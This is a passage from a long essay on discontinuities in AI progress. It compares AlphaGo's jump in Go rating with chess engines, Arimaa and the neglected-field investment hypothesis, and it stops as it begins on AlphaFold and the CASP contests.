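The version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol was not ten years ahead of the trend on any of these assumptions, so it falls short of AI Impacts' threshold for a substantial discontinuity. The later versions, AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, reach that threshold on some assumptions.

Those totals combine several steps, whereas AI Impacts compares each record with the one before it. At Christiano's rate of 200 points a year for the older programs, the version that beat Fan Hui was about six years ahead of Crazy Stone. AlphaGo Lee added less than three years to that, Master about five and Zero about one, so no single release was a ten-year jump. AlphaGo looks more like the start of a much steeper trend than a single leap, as do the ImageNet winners from 2012 onwards. From October 2015 to October 2017, its rating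 rose by about 1,000 points a year, five times the older rate. Self-play will have inflated that figure, but probably not fivefold.

The table's largest omission is the slowdown after 2012. Zen gained one rank on KGS in almost four years, or about 60 Elo points a year. At that rate, the AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui was 20 years ahead of the trend, and AlphaGo Zero was more than 50 years ahead. The slow years before 2011 posed the same difficulty in speech recognition. In Go, the KGS ranks and the matches against professionals and against Dickhut provide at least some direct evidence that the slowdown was real. But one rank is very little data for estimating a rate, and computer Go had paused before, in the late 1990s, and recovered. The longer trend is the better forecast of where the old programs would have been by 2017, and starting from the 2015 baseline is a reasonable way to account for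 the slowdown up to that point.

Rival programs were playing professionals on even terms about a year after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. In February 2016, Zen needed a four-stone handicap against a professional 8 dan. By July it could beat a 9 dan with two stones, and later that year it won one of three even games against Chikun Cho, who had beaten Crazy Stone in 2015 despite giving it three stones. In March 2017, a version of Zen and the Chinese program Fine Art each beat a professional 7 dan on even terms. AlphaGo's lead was equal to several years of progress at the old rate, but it lasted much less time once others adopted neural networks, which programmers had begun to do in late 2014, according to computer-go.info. DeepMind also put far more money and hardware into the problem than earlier teams had.

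The jump also depended on the size of the board. On the smaller 9×9 board, Yamashita found little improvement on CGOS when deep learning arrived, and remarked that progress seemed very hard. The 9×9 ratings alone would therefore give little reason to call 2016 a turning point. Games on the small board are shorter, so the older tree search could look much further towards the end. Programs were already winning games against professionals without a handicap on it in 2008, when they still needed nine handicap stones on the full board. The networks had less to add, and the best programs may also have been closer to perfect play.

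### What people had forecast

Experts disagreed about how long it would take a program to beat a professional Go player. Silver, Huang and colleagues wrote that this had seemed at least a decade away, and in 2014 Rémi Coulom, who wrote Crazy Stone and helped invent Monte Carlo tree search, guessed that it would take about ten years. Michael Bowling, a computer scientist known for work on game-playing programs, expected it to take five years at most.

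The best forecast came from Hiroshi Yamashita, the programmer who later drew the CGOS graph. In 2011 he extrapolated the progress of Go programs to the level of the best humans and was wrong by only about a year. Match results give a similar date. A program that needed a four-stone handicap against a 9 dan in March 2012 and gained a stone a year would have played such opponents evenly in late 2015 or early 2016, close to when AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol in March 2016.

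Yamashita's forecast was partly lucky, because the trend he extrapolated broke down soon afterwards, and other people who relied on it were wrong for several years. In a forum poll that yoyoma opened in March 2012, 22 of 27 voters expected a program to hold 7 dan on KGS within two years, but it took almost four. When Coulom guessed in 2014 that ten more years were needed, the handicap against top professionals had not changed for two years, so his guess was not absurd given the recent evidence. AlphaGo then brought progress back up to the earlier trend at once.

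AI Impacts' formula excludes progress that only brings performance back to the earlier trend, so the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui scores only two or three years against the 2012 baseline at 200 points a year. The same result came much earlier than Coulom expected in 2014, or than anyone playing against Crazy Stone in 2015 would have expected.

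## Chess: the same methods in a heavily studied game

In 2017 DeepMind applied the methods behind AlphaGo to chess, and the gain over existing programs was much smaller than in Go. Chess makes a useful comparison because people had been writing chess programs since the 1950s, as products and as a hobby. One rating list covers almost forty years of their work.

### The Swedish rating list

From 1984 to 2023 the Swedish Chess Computer Association (SSDF) played programs against one another on standard computers at tournament speed and published their Elo ratings. By May 2023 its list drew on 162,991 games by 435 computers, according to *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023). The table shows the leader at the end of selected years.

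| Year | Leading program | Rating | Average yearly gain since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1984 | Novag Super Constellation | 1,631 | |
| 1997 | HIARCS 6.0 | 2,418 | 61 |
| 2007 | Rybka 2.3.1 | 2,935 | 52 |
| 2008 | Deep Rybka 3 | 3,238 | 303 |
| 2012 | Deep Rybka 4 | 3,221 | −4 |
| 2016 | Komodo 9.1 | 3,366 | 36 |
| 2019 | Stockfish 10 | 3,529 | 54 |
| 2020 | Stockfish 12 | 3,573 | 44 |
| 2023 | Leela Chess Zero | 3,586 | 4 |

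AI Impacts assumed a straight-line trend from 1984 to 2018 and found no jump of ten years or more. The most notable jump, in 2008, was about four years. The top rating had risen by about 57 points a year until then, and in 2008 it rose by 303:

303 / 57 − 1 ≈ 4.3 years.

That year, SSDF moved some of its tests to computers with processors twice as fast and four times as many cores, and a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Grace found evidence that both changes contributed to the jump. The average program on the list gained 120 points at the time of the hardware change, and ratings also jumped on two other lists, which had kept their old hardware, when Rybka 3 arrived. Without the 120 points, the SSDF jump shrinks to about two years of progress.

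The top rating then hardly moved for five years. From 2007 to 2013 it rose by an average of 51 points a year, close to the earlier pace, so the 2008 jump brought progress forward without starting a faster trend. Grace gives a similar figure of about 50 points a year for the four decades up to 2013, and attributes roughly half of that gain to hardware.

### Deep Blue and Kasparov

In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov 3½ to 2½, becoming the first computer to beat a reigning world champion in a match at normal tournament speed. Many people regarded chess as a test of general intelligence, and all six games sold out a studio with about 500 seats. Scientific American later described the result as a signal of machines overtaking humanity.

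A steady trend can produce an event like this. A program that gains 50 rating points a year and starts 50 points behind the champion will be 50 points ahead after two years. Its expected score rises only from 43% to 57%, but that makes it the favorite to win a match. The public was following who won, not the gradual rise in ratings.

Deep Blue's win over Kasparov did not show that it was the stronger player. The match score implies a lead of 58 Elo points, but Kasparov would have won the match if he had won the last game. AI Impacts' *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) puts the year programs passed the best human at 2006, when Rybka reached 2,902 on the Swedish rating list and the highest human rating was Kasparov's 2,851. In 2002, Kasparov's successor as world champion, Vladimir Kramnik, had drawn 4–4 with Deep Fritz, which led the list that year at 2,759.

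Deep Blue never appeared on the Swedish list, because SSDF tested programs on standard computers and Deep Blue was a special-purpose machine, so the list can't show whether it was ahead of the trend. The best listed program in 1997 was 433 points below Kasparov's peak rating, so a machine that could match him was seven or eight years ahead of what people could run at home. The fairer comparison is with earlier special-purpose machines such as Deep Thought. Grace reproduces a graph that includes Deep Blue and several of these machines, and describes progress from the 1960s until 2008 as smooth on the scale of years.

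### AlphaZero's matches with Stockfish

DeepMind's AlphaZero played Stockfish, the program that had won the 2016 Top Chess Engine Championship. Stockfish, like Deep Blue, used alpha–beta search, which looks ahead through possible moves and drops a line as soon as it is provably worse than another. It scored each position by adding up features that experts had chosen, such as pawn structure and king safety, each with a tuned weight.

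AlphaZero instead used Monte Carlo tree search guided by neural evaluation, as AlphaGo had, but a single network estimated both the expected result *v* and a probability *p* for each legal move. Like AlphaGo Zero, it learned only from games against itself, starting with random moves. Apart from a small term that keeps the network's parameters from growing too large, training minimised

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ *π* log *p*,

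where *z* is the actual result (1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −1 for a loss), *π* is the probability that the search gave each move, and the sum runs over all legal moves. The first term penalises wrong predictions of the result. The second trains the network to guess which moves the search will prefer, which makes the next search more efficient.

*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) reports that AlphaZero overtook Stockfish after four hours of training. The Chess.com news report *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match* emphasized this figure. But 5,000 of Google's TPUs, chips designed for neural networks, generated the practice games during that time. One TPU would have needed more than two years to generate them.

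In 2018, Silver, Hubert and colleagues at DeepMind described a second, larger match in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*.

| | First match (2017) | Second match (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's wins, draws and losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's score | 64% | 57% |
| Implied lead | 100 Elo points | 52 Elo points |
| Thinking time | 1 minute per move | 3 hours per game, plus 15 seconds per move |
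| Stockfish's hardware | 64 threads, 1 GB for stored positions | 44 processor cores, 32 GB for stored positions |
| AlphaZero's hardware | 4 TPUs | 4 TPUs and 44 processor cores |

The first result shocked the chess world, Doggers reported in *AlphaZero Chess*, but it also drew complaints. Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original authors, objected that a fixed minute per move kept Stockfish from spending longer on critical positions, that it had far too little memory for so many threads, and that the version was a year old. The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura exaggerated when he compared the match to a supercomputer playing against a laptop, since AlphaZero needed its thousands of chips only for training. Still, the two programs' hardware was too different for an equal contest.

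The second match addressed several of these objections, and AlphaZero's lead fell by about half. The fall is unlikely to be due to chance, because a 95% confidence interval for the first match runs from roughly 70 to 130 points. The objections probably had some merit, though longer thinking times may also have caused more draws. AlphaZero also beat a development version of Stockfish from January 2018 and a version with a strong library of opening moves.

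The next table gives both leads in years of earlier progress, minus one year for the age of the Stockfish version that AlphaZero played.

| Earlier trend | Points per year | First match | Second match |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swedish list, 1984 to 2016 | 54 | 0.8 years | none |
| Grace's long-run figure | 50 | 1.0 years | none |
| Swedish list, 2008 to 2016 | 16 | 5.2 years | 2.3 years |

The last row uses the slow years after the 2008 jump as its baseline, which makes AlphaZero look furthest ahead. Even so, it is at most about five years ahead. AlphaZero's result in the second match is almost exactly on the longer trend.

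Draws make these figures hard to interpret. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress Elo differences in high-level chess, and 84% of the games in the second match were draws. AlphaZero won 155 of the other 161. Those games alone would imply a lead of about 565 points, or nine years of progress. That figure isn't comparable with the Swedish trend, which counts draws, but it suggests that 52 points understates the improvement. AlphaZero also beat Stockfish with a tenth of its opponent's thinking time, so a tenfold cut lowered its rating by less than 52 points. Grace quotes a rule of thumb from chess forums that a tenfold change in speed should change a rating by about 200 points.

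A ten-year jump may not have been possible. It would have required a lead of about 600 points, which means scoring 97% against Stockfish. Experts believe that chess is a draw with best play, so even a perfect player might not have scored that high. The lack of a ten-year jump is therefore weak evidence about the new method, as it was with AlexNet's plain error rate.

### Neural evaluation in ordinary engines

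DeepMind never released AlphaZero, but volunteers used its published methods to build an open-source program, Leela Chess Zero, which runs on graphics processors. Leela lost a 100-game championship final to Stockfish by one point in February 2019. It beat Stockfish 52.5–47.5 in the April 2020 final and lost to it 53.5–46.5 in the July 2020 final. Each of these margins corresponds to a lead of at most 25 Elo points, or about half a year of progress.

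In August 2020 Stockfish's developers added a neural network of their own to score positions in place of the hand-made features, but kept the alpha–beta search. The network's design, NNUE, came from programs for shogi (Japanese chess). A typical move changes only a few of the network's inputs, so the program can run quickly on an ordinary processor by updating only part of the calculation. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE evaluation* reports a gain of 93 Elo points over 60,000 test games. That equals 1.7 years of progress at the Swedish list's rate, with no elapsed time to subtract because the two versions date from the same day.

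Other estimates from 2020 are a little higher. Doggers reports a gain of 130 Elo points in *Stockfish 12 Released, 130 Elo Points Stronger*, but this compares two full releases, which differ in more than the network. A commenter in the forum thread *SPCC* called the network a real step change and thought the old version would need about three years to catch up. Larry Kaufman, a developer of the rival program Komodo, guessed in *Stockfish 12 has arrived!* that Stockfish 11 would need three to four times the speed to match Stockfish 12.

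Tests between versions of the same program exaggerate gains, as they did for AlphaGo. *Benchmarking an old chess engine on new hardware* reports that Stockfish 13 was 631 points above Stockfish 3 in the project's own tests, but only 379 points above it on CCRL, a list that includes many programs. If the same ratio applies to the 2020 gain, it shrinks from 93 points to 56, or about one year of progress.

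Rating lists show no upward break after chess engines switched to neural networks. The Swedish list's top rating rose by 44 points in 2020, less than in an average year, and by 13 in the next three years. In May 2022 Leela led with 3,591, 15 points ahead of Stockfish 13, according to *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2022-05* (2022). The list had weaknesses by 2017. A critic in the forum thread *In case you missed it* complained that the leader's rating that year came from only 320 games, many of them against very old programs.

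In the CCRL figures, Stockfish 13 (2021) is rated 379 points higher than Stockfish 3 (2013), a gain of about 47 points a year, which is close to Grace's figure for earlier decades. Giving Stockfish 3 eight times as much computing power, roughly the improvement in hardware over that period, closed half of the gap. Stockfish's developers claim a gain of 80 points a year from 2016 to 2021, but this figure comes from their own tests and falls to about 48 with the same correction for self-play.

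Progress has continued in moderate steps. In the developers' tests, Stockfish 16 gained up to 50 points over its predecessor, versions 17 and 18 gained up to 46 each, and Stockfish 19, released in 2026, gained up to 44. AlphaZero's approach still contributes to these gains, because Stockfish's network is now trained on positions that Leela has evaluated. The training data for Stockfish 18 included more than 100 billion such positions.

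### Why the jump was larger in Go

The chess results show that neural networks and self-play do not bring a huge jump in every game. AlphaGo Zero was over 3,200 Elo points above the best commercial Go program of 2015, while AlphaZero, which used nearly the same algorithm, was at most about 100 points above Stockfish in chess. Much of the difference must come from how strong the older programs already were.

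Past effort is one possible reason, but the games also differ. Chess programmers could write useful rules for judging a position. *Learning to Play* (2026) explains that nobody found rules that worked well for Go, so programs had to learn from examples. Go also suits convolutional networks better. A local pattern of stones follows the same rules anywhere on the board, whereas a chess pawn moves differently on its starting row and a queen can cross the whole board in one move. Stockfish was also already far better than the best humans, and draws in chess limit how large a lead can look.

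Shogi helps separate these explanations. Its rules are as awkward for a convolutional network as those of chess, and its best programs also used alpha–beta search, but draws are rare. In 2018 AlphaZero won 91% of its games against Elmo, the reigning computer champion, which implies a lead of about 400 points. So awkward rules alone can't explain the small lead in chess. Draws are probably part of the reason, but shogi programs had only recently begun to beat human champions and may have had more room to improve. Motohiro Isozaki, who wrote the search program that Elmo used, put AlphaZero's lead at no more than 100 to 200 points and expected others to catch up within one or two years.

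Effort is also hard to measure. Individuals, pairs and university groups wrote most of the leading Go programs, but Robert Houdart wrote Houdini, the top-rated chess program in 2013, by himself. He credited ideas from open-source programs for much of its strength, so counting developers would miss most of the work behind it. The contrast between chess and Go fits the idea that neglected problems produce larger jumps, but the games differ in so many other ways that comparing them can't show how much neglect contributed.

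## Sudden investment in neglected problems as an explanation

One explanation for AlphaGo's jump is that hardly anyone had been funding progress in Go. Then one of the world's richest companies took up the problem, and the field did many years' work in about two. On this hypothesis, the amount of effort jumped, while the progress made per unit of effort, such as a programmer's year or an hour of computing time, kept rising at its usual pace.

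Effort here includes hardware. In the areas of computing that Grace studied in 2013, better algorithms brought gains roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from better hardware, so hardware accounted for roughly half to two-thirds of the progress. A team that suddenly uses far more hardware than its predecessors should therefore exceed the old trend even with ordinary methods.

### How much of AlphaGo's lead was hardware

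Miles Brundage, who studies AI forecasting and policy, argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* (2016) that people should account for the hardware, data and staff behind an AI milestone before reading it as a sign of better methods. He wrote this ten days before AlphaGo's match with Lee Sedol.

DeepMind tested AlphaGo on different amounts of hardware, from 48 CPUs and one GPU to 1,920 CPUs and 280 GPUs. Its rating rose from about 2,200 on the smallest setup to well over 3,000 on the largest, which is the difference between a strong amateur and a professional. Crazy Stone used slightly fewer than 48 CPUs and no GPUs, and Brundage found no earlier Go program that used more than about 36 CPUs.

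The version of AlphaGo that beat Fan Hui ran on 1,202 CPUs and 176 GPUs. The table converts AlphaGo's lead over Crazy Stone into years of progress at the rate older programs improved, 200 Elo points a year, with different allowances for hardware. The second row shows the result if Crazy Stone had run on 25 times as many processors, using Grace's figure of 100 points per doubling.

| Comparison | Lead in Elo points | Years of progress |
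|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo with one GPU | about 270 | 1.4 |
| Match version, against a Crazy Stone with 25 times the processors | about 750 | 3.8 |
| AlphaGo on one machine with eight GPUs | 961 | 4.8 |
| Match version, no allowance | 1,215 | 6.1 |

Hardware used during play therefore accounts for roughly a fifth to three-quarters of the six-year jump, depending on what counts as a fair comparison. Brundage leaned towards the first row and suggested that AlphaGo with one GPU might have been no better than the newest version of Zen.

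That row probably overstates the hardware's contribution. AlphaGo's search queues positions for its networks to evaluate, and one GPU can evaluate only a fraction of them in the time allowed. DeepMind also gave AlphaGo two seconds a move in the hardware tests, compared with about five in the tournament that produced Crazy Stone's rating. Going from one GPU to eight added about 690 points. Going from that single machine to the cluster that played Fan Hui, which had more than 20 times as many CPUs and GPUs, added only 250. So the hardware that no small team could match was worth little more than a year of progress, and a university laboratory could have afforded a machine with eight GPUs.

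Silver and colleagues report that AlphaGo, running on a single machine, won 494 of 495 games against other Go programs. That record is hard to attribute to spending on the hardware it played on.

### Staff, data and training

Brundage put AlphaGo's team at 15 to 20 people. The lower figure comes from a remark by David Silver, one of the project's leaders, and the higher one from the number of authors on the paper. Brundage knew of no earlier Go program with a team nearly as large, and compared the effort to IBM's work on Deep Blue. Silver and another leader, Aja Huang, already knew a great deal about Go programs. Some progress is to be expected when a company puts that many experts on one problem, so Brundage thought people should be slightly less impressed by AlphaGo.

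The data adjustment has held up less well. AlphaGo's policy network learned from a large collection of games on KGS, and Brundage suspected that the size of the collection had helped. But about 170,000 KGS games were publicly available, and a much smaller team at Facebook trained on them too. Brundage also wrote that nobody would know how much AlphaGo depended on human games until DeepMind trained it by self-play alone. DeepMind did this the next year with AlphaGo Zero, which showed that human games weren't necessary.

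DeepMind's spending is easier to see in training. According to the *AlphaGo tutorial slides*, training the policy network alone took four weeks on 50 GPUs, and training the value network then took 30 million games of self-play. These figures understate what DeepMind spent because they leave out the trial runs that any such project needs to choose the size of its networks and many other settings.

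Brundage later found a similar mixture of spending and method behind progress in Atari games, which researchers use to test programs that learn by trial and error. The usual score is a median over about fifty games, scaled so that random play gets 0% and a professional games tester gets 100%. The best score rose from about 150% in 2016 to 434% at the end of 2017, but the program that set the 2017 record used far more computing power than earlier ones. *Review of my 2017 Forecasts* (Brundage, 2018) gives 223% as the best score that Brundage knew of among programs with resources comparable to those of 2016. On that comparison, about a quarter of the year's gain came without extra resources. Marc Bellemare, an expert on these games whom Brundage consulted, said that such records partly measure how much computing power researchers have.

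### Facebook's Darkforest and Zen

Facebook's program Darkforest is a way to check whether money was all that DeepMind added. If it was, a small team with the same ideas should have been far behind in everything. According to *FML-based Prediction Agent and Its Application to Game of Go* (2017), two people, Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu, did most of the work on Darkforest, starting in May 2015. *Better Computer Go Player with Neural Network and Long-term Prediction* (Tian and Zhu, 2015) describes a network that learned to predict the next three moves rather than only the next one. It played well after about two weeks of training on four GPUs.

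Tian and Zhu and DeepMind both tested their networks, without any search, against Pachi, an open-source program that simulated 100,000 games before every move.

| Network, playing without search | Wins against Pachi | Implied Elo difference |
|---|---|---|
| Best published network before Darkforest | 11% | −363 |
| Darkforest | 73% | +169 |
| AlphaGo's policy network, after self-play | 85% | +301 |

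Two people had improved on the earlier network by about 530 points in roughly a year. DeepMind's large team had a network about 130 points better than theirs, which is less than a year of progress at the old rate. This gave DeepMind only a slight lead in choosing moves without search.

The complete programs were much further apart. With search and 44 GPUs, Darkforest held a 5 dan rank on KGS, and Tian and Zhu considered it level with Zen and Crazy Stone. AlphaGo, running on eight GPUs, was almost 1,000 points above Crazy Stone. Playing hardware can't explain that gap, because Darkforest had more than five times as many GPUs. AlphaGo's value network, which Darkforest lacked, explains part of it, adding about 470 points. Engineering probably explains another part. Darkforest's search waited for its network's output at every new position, while AlphaGo's continued with a faster, cruder guide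 until the output arrived. DeepMind's resources seem to have mattered mainly because they provided more people to work on such problems and more computing power for training.

Small teams were also gaining quickly before they could have copied AlphaGo. Darkforest had climbed two or three ranks in a few months by January 2016. That month it came third in a KGS tournament, which it would have won if a fault in its time management had not lost it a winning position against Zen. Zen reached 7 dan the day after DeepMind announced AlphaGo, reportedly with the help of neural networks. Training a network and building it into a program takes more than a day, so any such work began before the announcement. Go programs would very likely have left their plateau in 2016 without DeepMind, although perhaps not so fast.

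After DeepMind published its methods, Zen's developers added a value network. By about September 2016 the new version held 8 dan on KGS and was beating some professionals, according to the forum thread *Zen19K 8d*. One contributor estimated that it would rank around 400th among the world's professionals in very fast games and around 800th with two hours or more per player, while Fan Hui ranked 533rd. These estimates are guesses from a handful of fast games, and some opponents may not have been trying hard. If they are roughly right, Zen came close to Fan Hui's level in fast games within a year of his loss to AlphaGo.

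Rival programs caught up quickly, which counts against the simplest form of the neglect hypothesis. If DeepMind's lead had come from spending alone, publishing the design would have done little for anyone without a similar budget. But finding a method costs much more than copying one, and DeepMind had already paid to find this one. By 2017 companies were also funding the leading rivals, so the programs that caught up were not all small projects.

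### Training compute in the later versions

The case for spending as an explanation is stronger for AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero. OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* found that the compute used in the largest training runs rose 300,000-fold between AlexNet and AlphaGo Zero. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* describes AlphaGo Zero as the largest experiment up to then and puts its cost at about $10 million. The price of computing was falling tenfold only every four to twelve years. Over the five years between the two systems, cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 3 to 18, so spending on the largest run must have grown at least 16,000-fold.

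Analysts who later fitted trend lines to the training compute of many AI systems found AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero well above the rest. When they fitted a line to record-setting systems only, leaving out these two made the fit much better and greatly changed the upper estimate of the slope. DeepMind was spending far more than the rest of the field during the same two years that its Go programs' ratings rose by about 1,000 points a year.

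The adjustment for the first AlphaGo doesn't work well for these later versions. Okun, reporting from the match against Ke Jie in May 2017, says the version playing there ran on a single machine and needed a tenth of the computation of the one that beat Lee Sedol. Yet it was over 1,000 Elo points stronger. The gains therefore no longer came from extra hardware during play, so the adjustment has to account for the compute DeepMind used in training. No one has published how many Elo points a doubling of training compute would have given the older programs, which mostly learned little from data. Without that figure, the later jump can't be divided between spending and method the way the first jump can.

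OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* describes a pattern that fits this history. A new ability first requires a lot of compute, and better methods then greatly reduce the amount needed. A chart of the best result in each year shows the first step but not the later reductions in compute.

### Arimaa

Arimaa is a board game that people can play with a chess set. After Deep Blue beat Kasparov, Omar Syed, a computer engineer, designed it to be easy for people and hard for computers. It attracted far fewer programmers than chess and never had a backer like Google. Human players beat the programs in an annual challenge for more than a decade, until David Wu's program Sharp won in 2015.

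Sharp had gained about 400 Elo points in the year before. A couple of changes added about 80 points each, a few added 25 to 35, and many smaller ones made up the rest. Computers passed the milestone in Arimaa within months of AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui, but without a sudden investment or any one large idea.

The case supports part of the neglect hypothesis. A gain of 400 points is two years of progress at the old rate in Go, and a game that hundreds of people had worked on can't have had so many useful changes left to make. The case also shows that neglect alone need not produce a sudden jump. A small field with many easy improvements available can still make them one at a time if nobody has the resources to make them together. Measuring how far ahead of schedule Sharp was would require a longer record of ratings for Arimaa programs.

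### Why jumps might become rarer as a field grows

In the 2021 discussion with Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano argued that rapid progress was possible in Go because there had been so little investment in playing it better. In his view, many people work on a goal once it is obviously valuable, and progress in fields with a lot of money and people is mostly gradual by most measures. He expects large jumps to get much rarer as a technology becomes more like an industry.

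His reason is that a new method usually starts out worse than the old one and needs work before it overtakes it. In a small field, nobody watches that work, so people first hear of the method when it sets a record. In a large field, people notice the method early, invest in it, and publish results along the way, so an observer can see the two performance curves approaching each other and estimate when they will cross. Neural translation followed this course at the WMT contests, where it was behind the older systems in 2015 and ahead of them in 2016.

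Christiano allows one exception for a large project kept private until perhaps twenty person-years of work have gone into it. Outsiders then see a leap, even though the project's staff saw steady improvement. AlphaGo was partly such a case, since it beat Fan Hui in October 2015 but DeepMind didn't announce the result until late January 2016.

A simple model shows why numbers should smooth progress. Suppose a field makes *n* independent improvements a year, with an average size *m* and a standard deviation *s*. Its yearly progress averages *nm* and varies by about *s*√*n*, so the variation relative to the average is

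*s* / (*m*√*n*).

A field that grows a hundredfold makes progress ten times as steady only if the improvements are independent and none is enormous compared with the rest. If a few ideas account for most of the total progress, adding researchers steadies it much less. Independence is also doubtful, because deep networks improved image recognition, speech, translation and Go within a few years.

### Whether forecasters can see spending coming

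A jump caused by spending should be easier to foresee than one caused by a new idea, because forecasters can estimate the effect of added resources. Brundage did this for the Lee Sedol match. He extrapolated from DeepMind's results for different numbers of GPUs to about five minutes of thinking per move, and got a rating of roughly 3,500, close to Lee's. He wrote that more hardware and thinking time might therefore be enough by themselves. Because DeepMind was also improving the program's methods, he gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning. About a year before the Fan Hui match was announced, a gathering of specialists in game-playing AI had generally agreed that a concerted effort by Google or a similar company could speed up progress in Go.

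There was also public evidence that such an effort might be under way. Silver and Huang helped develop the network that won 11% of its games against Pachi, and they described it in a paper well before the match with Fan Hui. An attentive reader could have guessed that DeepMind was serious about Go, but could not have known about the 15 to 20 people or the hundreds of GPUs, and a forecast of this kind needs those numbers.

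Limits on spending can also help forecasters. One estimate from around 2020 put the cost of a secret American AI project on the scale of the Manhattan Project at about $1 trillion over five years, while the largest known AI projects cost about $100 million. That is a 10,000-fold difference, or about 13 doublings. With the compute in the largest training runs doubling every 3.5 months, the project would have been just under four years ahead in compute. This falls short of a ten-year jump on that measure because ordinary spending was already growing so fast.

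An idea gives a forecaster less to work with, though the difference is smaller than it sounds. Researchers had been training networks to choose Go moves since the 1990s, and Tian and Zhu call the approach a long-standing idea. The new factor was hardware fast enough for deep networks. Brundage guessed that the same project would have failed ten or twenty years earlier, and might have gone from amateur to superhuman play in one step ten or twenty years later.

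### Redrawing the field, and methods that crowds overlook

Critics of Christiano's argument point out that "neglected" has no fixed meaning. Few people were working on aeroplanes when the Wright brothers flew, but many were working on flight if balloons and airships count. After the fact, someone can explain any jump by defining the area narrowly enough to call it neglected, or any smooth progress by defining it broadly enough to call it crowded. Go was a small field in 2015, but game-playing AI, and AI in general, had plenty of researchers.

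Defenders reply that the model predicts this. Progress should look jumpier in narrower fields, and the jumps should average out over wider ones. To assess cases where small companies suddenly overtake large ones, they propose looking at the returns on all start-ups together. If start-ups earned 100% a year and the rest of the economy 5%, small entrants would be finding things that others had missed, but if start-ups earned 10%, their successes would be the ordinary rewards of risk. However, averaging needs a common measure, and the average may not be what matters. The atomic bomb had enormous consequences, even though it may have been a modest step in military technology as a whole.

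Researchers in a crowded field can also overlook a method. AlexNet is the clearest example among the results covered so far, since three researchers with two GPUs beat teams from established laboratories. No rich organisation had newly entered the field, although the ImageNet collection was a large investment in data. Deep networks also brought a jump in speech recognition, which was not a neglected problem. Companies such as IBM had worked on it for years, and the US government had funded it.

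Those jumps were worth only a few years of progress each, so they don't refute the claim that *large* jumps are rare in busy fields. They do show that several years of progress can arrive at once without a sudden rise in spending. In Go, spending and method changed at the same time, so new ideas may not account for all the progress that the hardware used for play can't explain. Some of it may have come from spending on staff and training.

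### Data that would test the explanation

Brundage suggested comparing AlphaGo with Darkforest on equal hardware, and running Crazy Stone or Zen on a cluster like AlphaGo's. No one has published results for either comparison, but Facebook released Darkforest's code in 2016, so at least that program can still be tested. If a strong older program gained 500 points from the larger cluster, AlphaGo's jump would shrink by two and a half years. A gain of almost nothing would show that spending more on hardware would not have helped the older methods.

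Monthly ratings from DeepMind's own records, going back to the start of the project, would be better evidence. Comparing them with the number of staff and GPUs would show whether AlphaGo's strength rose in step with resources or jumped when the value network was added. Only a jump at constant resources could clearly be attributed to a new idea.

To test the wider claim, researchers would have to define the fields before looking at their progress, then estimate how many people and how much money each field had in every year. They could start with AI Impacts' 38 trends, although staffing data for older fields, such as nineteenth-century shipbuilding, may be hard to find. If the neglect hypothesis is right, the largest discontinuities should occur in the fields with the least prior effort, coincide with a rise in spending, and mostly disappear when progress is plotted against cumulative effort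 instead of calendar time. A large jump in a well-funded field with steady budgets would count against the hypothesis. DeepMind's later move into protein structure prediction is a useful case because biologists had worked on that problem for decades and had measured their progress in regular contests.

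## AlphaFold at the protein structure prediction contests

A protein is a chain of amino acids, often hundreds of them, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. The shape largely determines what the protein does in a cell. Biologists can read the sequence of amino acids cheaply from a gene, but measuring the shape with X-rays or an electron microscope can take years and may fail. Experiments in 1961 showed that the sequence fixes the shape, with some exceptions, so a computer should in principle be able to work out the shape from the sequence. There are too many possible arrangements for it to try them all. Bouatta, Sorger and AlQuraishi (2021), in *Protein structure prediction by AlphaFold2*, cite an estimate that a chain of 100 amino acids would need about 10⁵² years to fold by random search, whereas most simple proteins fold within seconds.

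### A blind contest and its score

In the early 1990s several groups reported rapid progress in predicting protein shapes, but some may have been "predicting" shapes they already knew, according to *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* (Lupas, Pereira and colleagues, 2021). In 1994 John Moult of the University of Maryland and other scientists started a blind contest, the Critical Assessment of Structure Prediction (CASP). Every two years the organisers collect proteins whose shapes experimenters have just measured or are about to measure, and publish only the sequences. Teams usually have three weeks to submit predictions. Independent assessors then compare the predictions with the measured shapes, without knowing which team made which prediction.

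The main score is the global distance test, or GDT. A program lays the predicted shape over the measured one and checks the position of one carbon atom in each amino acid. It finds the percentage of these atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of the right place (an ångström is a ten-billionth of a metre, about the size of a small atom) and averages the four percentages:

GDT = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4.

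A prediction scores 50, for example, if 15% of its atoms are within 1 ångström of their experimental positions, 40% within 2, 65% within 4 and 80% within 8. At that level the chain usually follows the right overall path, but many details are wrong. Random predictions score about 20. Above 90, the remaining differences from the experimental structure are about as small as the errors in the experiments.

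Some proteins' shapes are much easier to predict than others because a program can use the known shape of a related protein as a template. The hardest targets, which CASP calls free modelling targets, have no detectable relative whose shape is known.

### Flat years, then gains from evolutionary data

The first contest's predictions for the hardest targets were essentially random. Scores improved over the next few contests, but Lupas and colleagues say overall progress largely stalled from 2002 to 2016. Mohammed AlQuraishi, a biologist who competed in 2018, dates the end of the stall a little earlier. His blog post *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) describes about ten years of almost no progress on the hardest targets before 2012, slight improvement in 2014 and a clear advance in 2016.

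The advance came from evolutionary data. Many species have their own versions of the same protein. When a mutation changes one amino acid, another that touches it may also have to change for the protein to keep working. Two positions that tend to mutate together are therefore likely to be in contact, even if they are far apart along the chain. A list of such contacts narrows down the protein's possible shapes.

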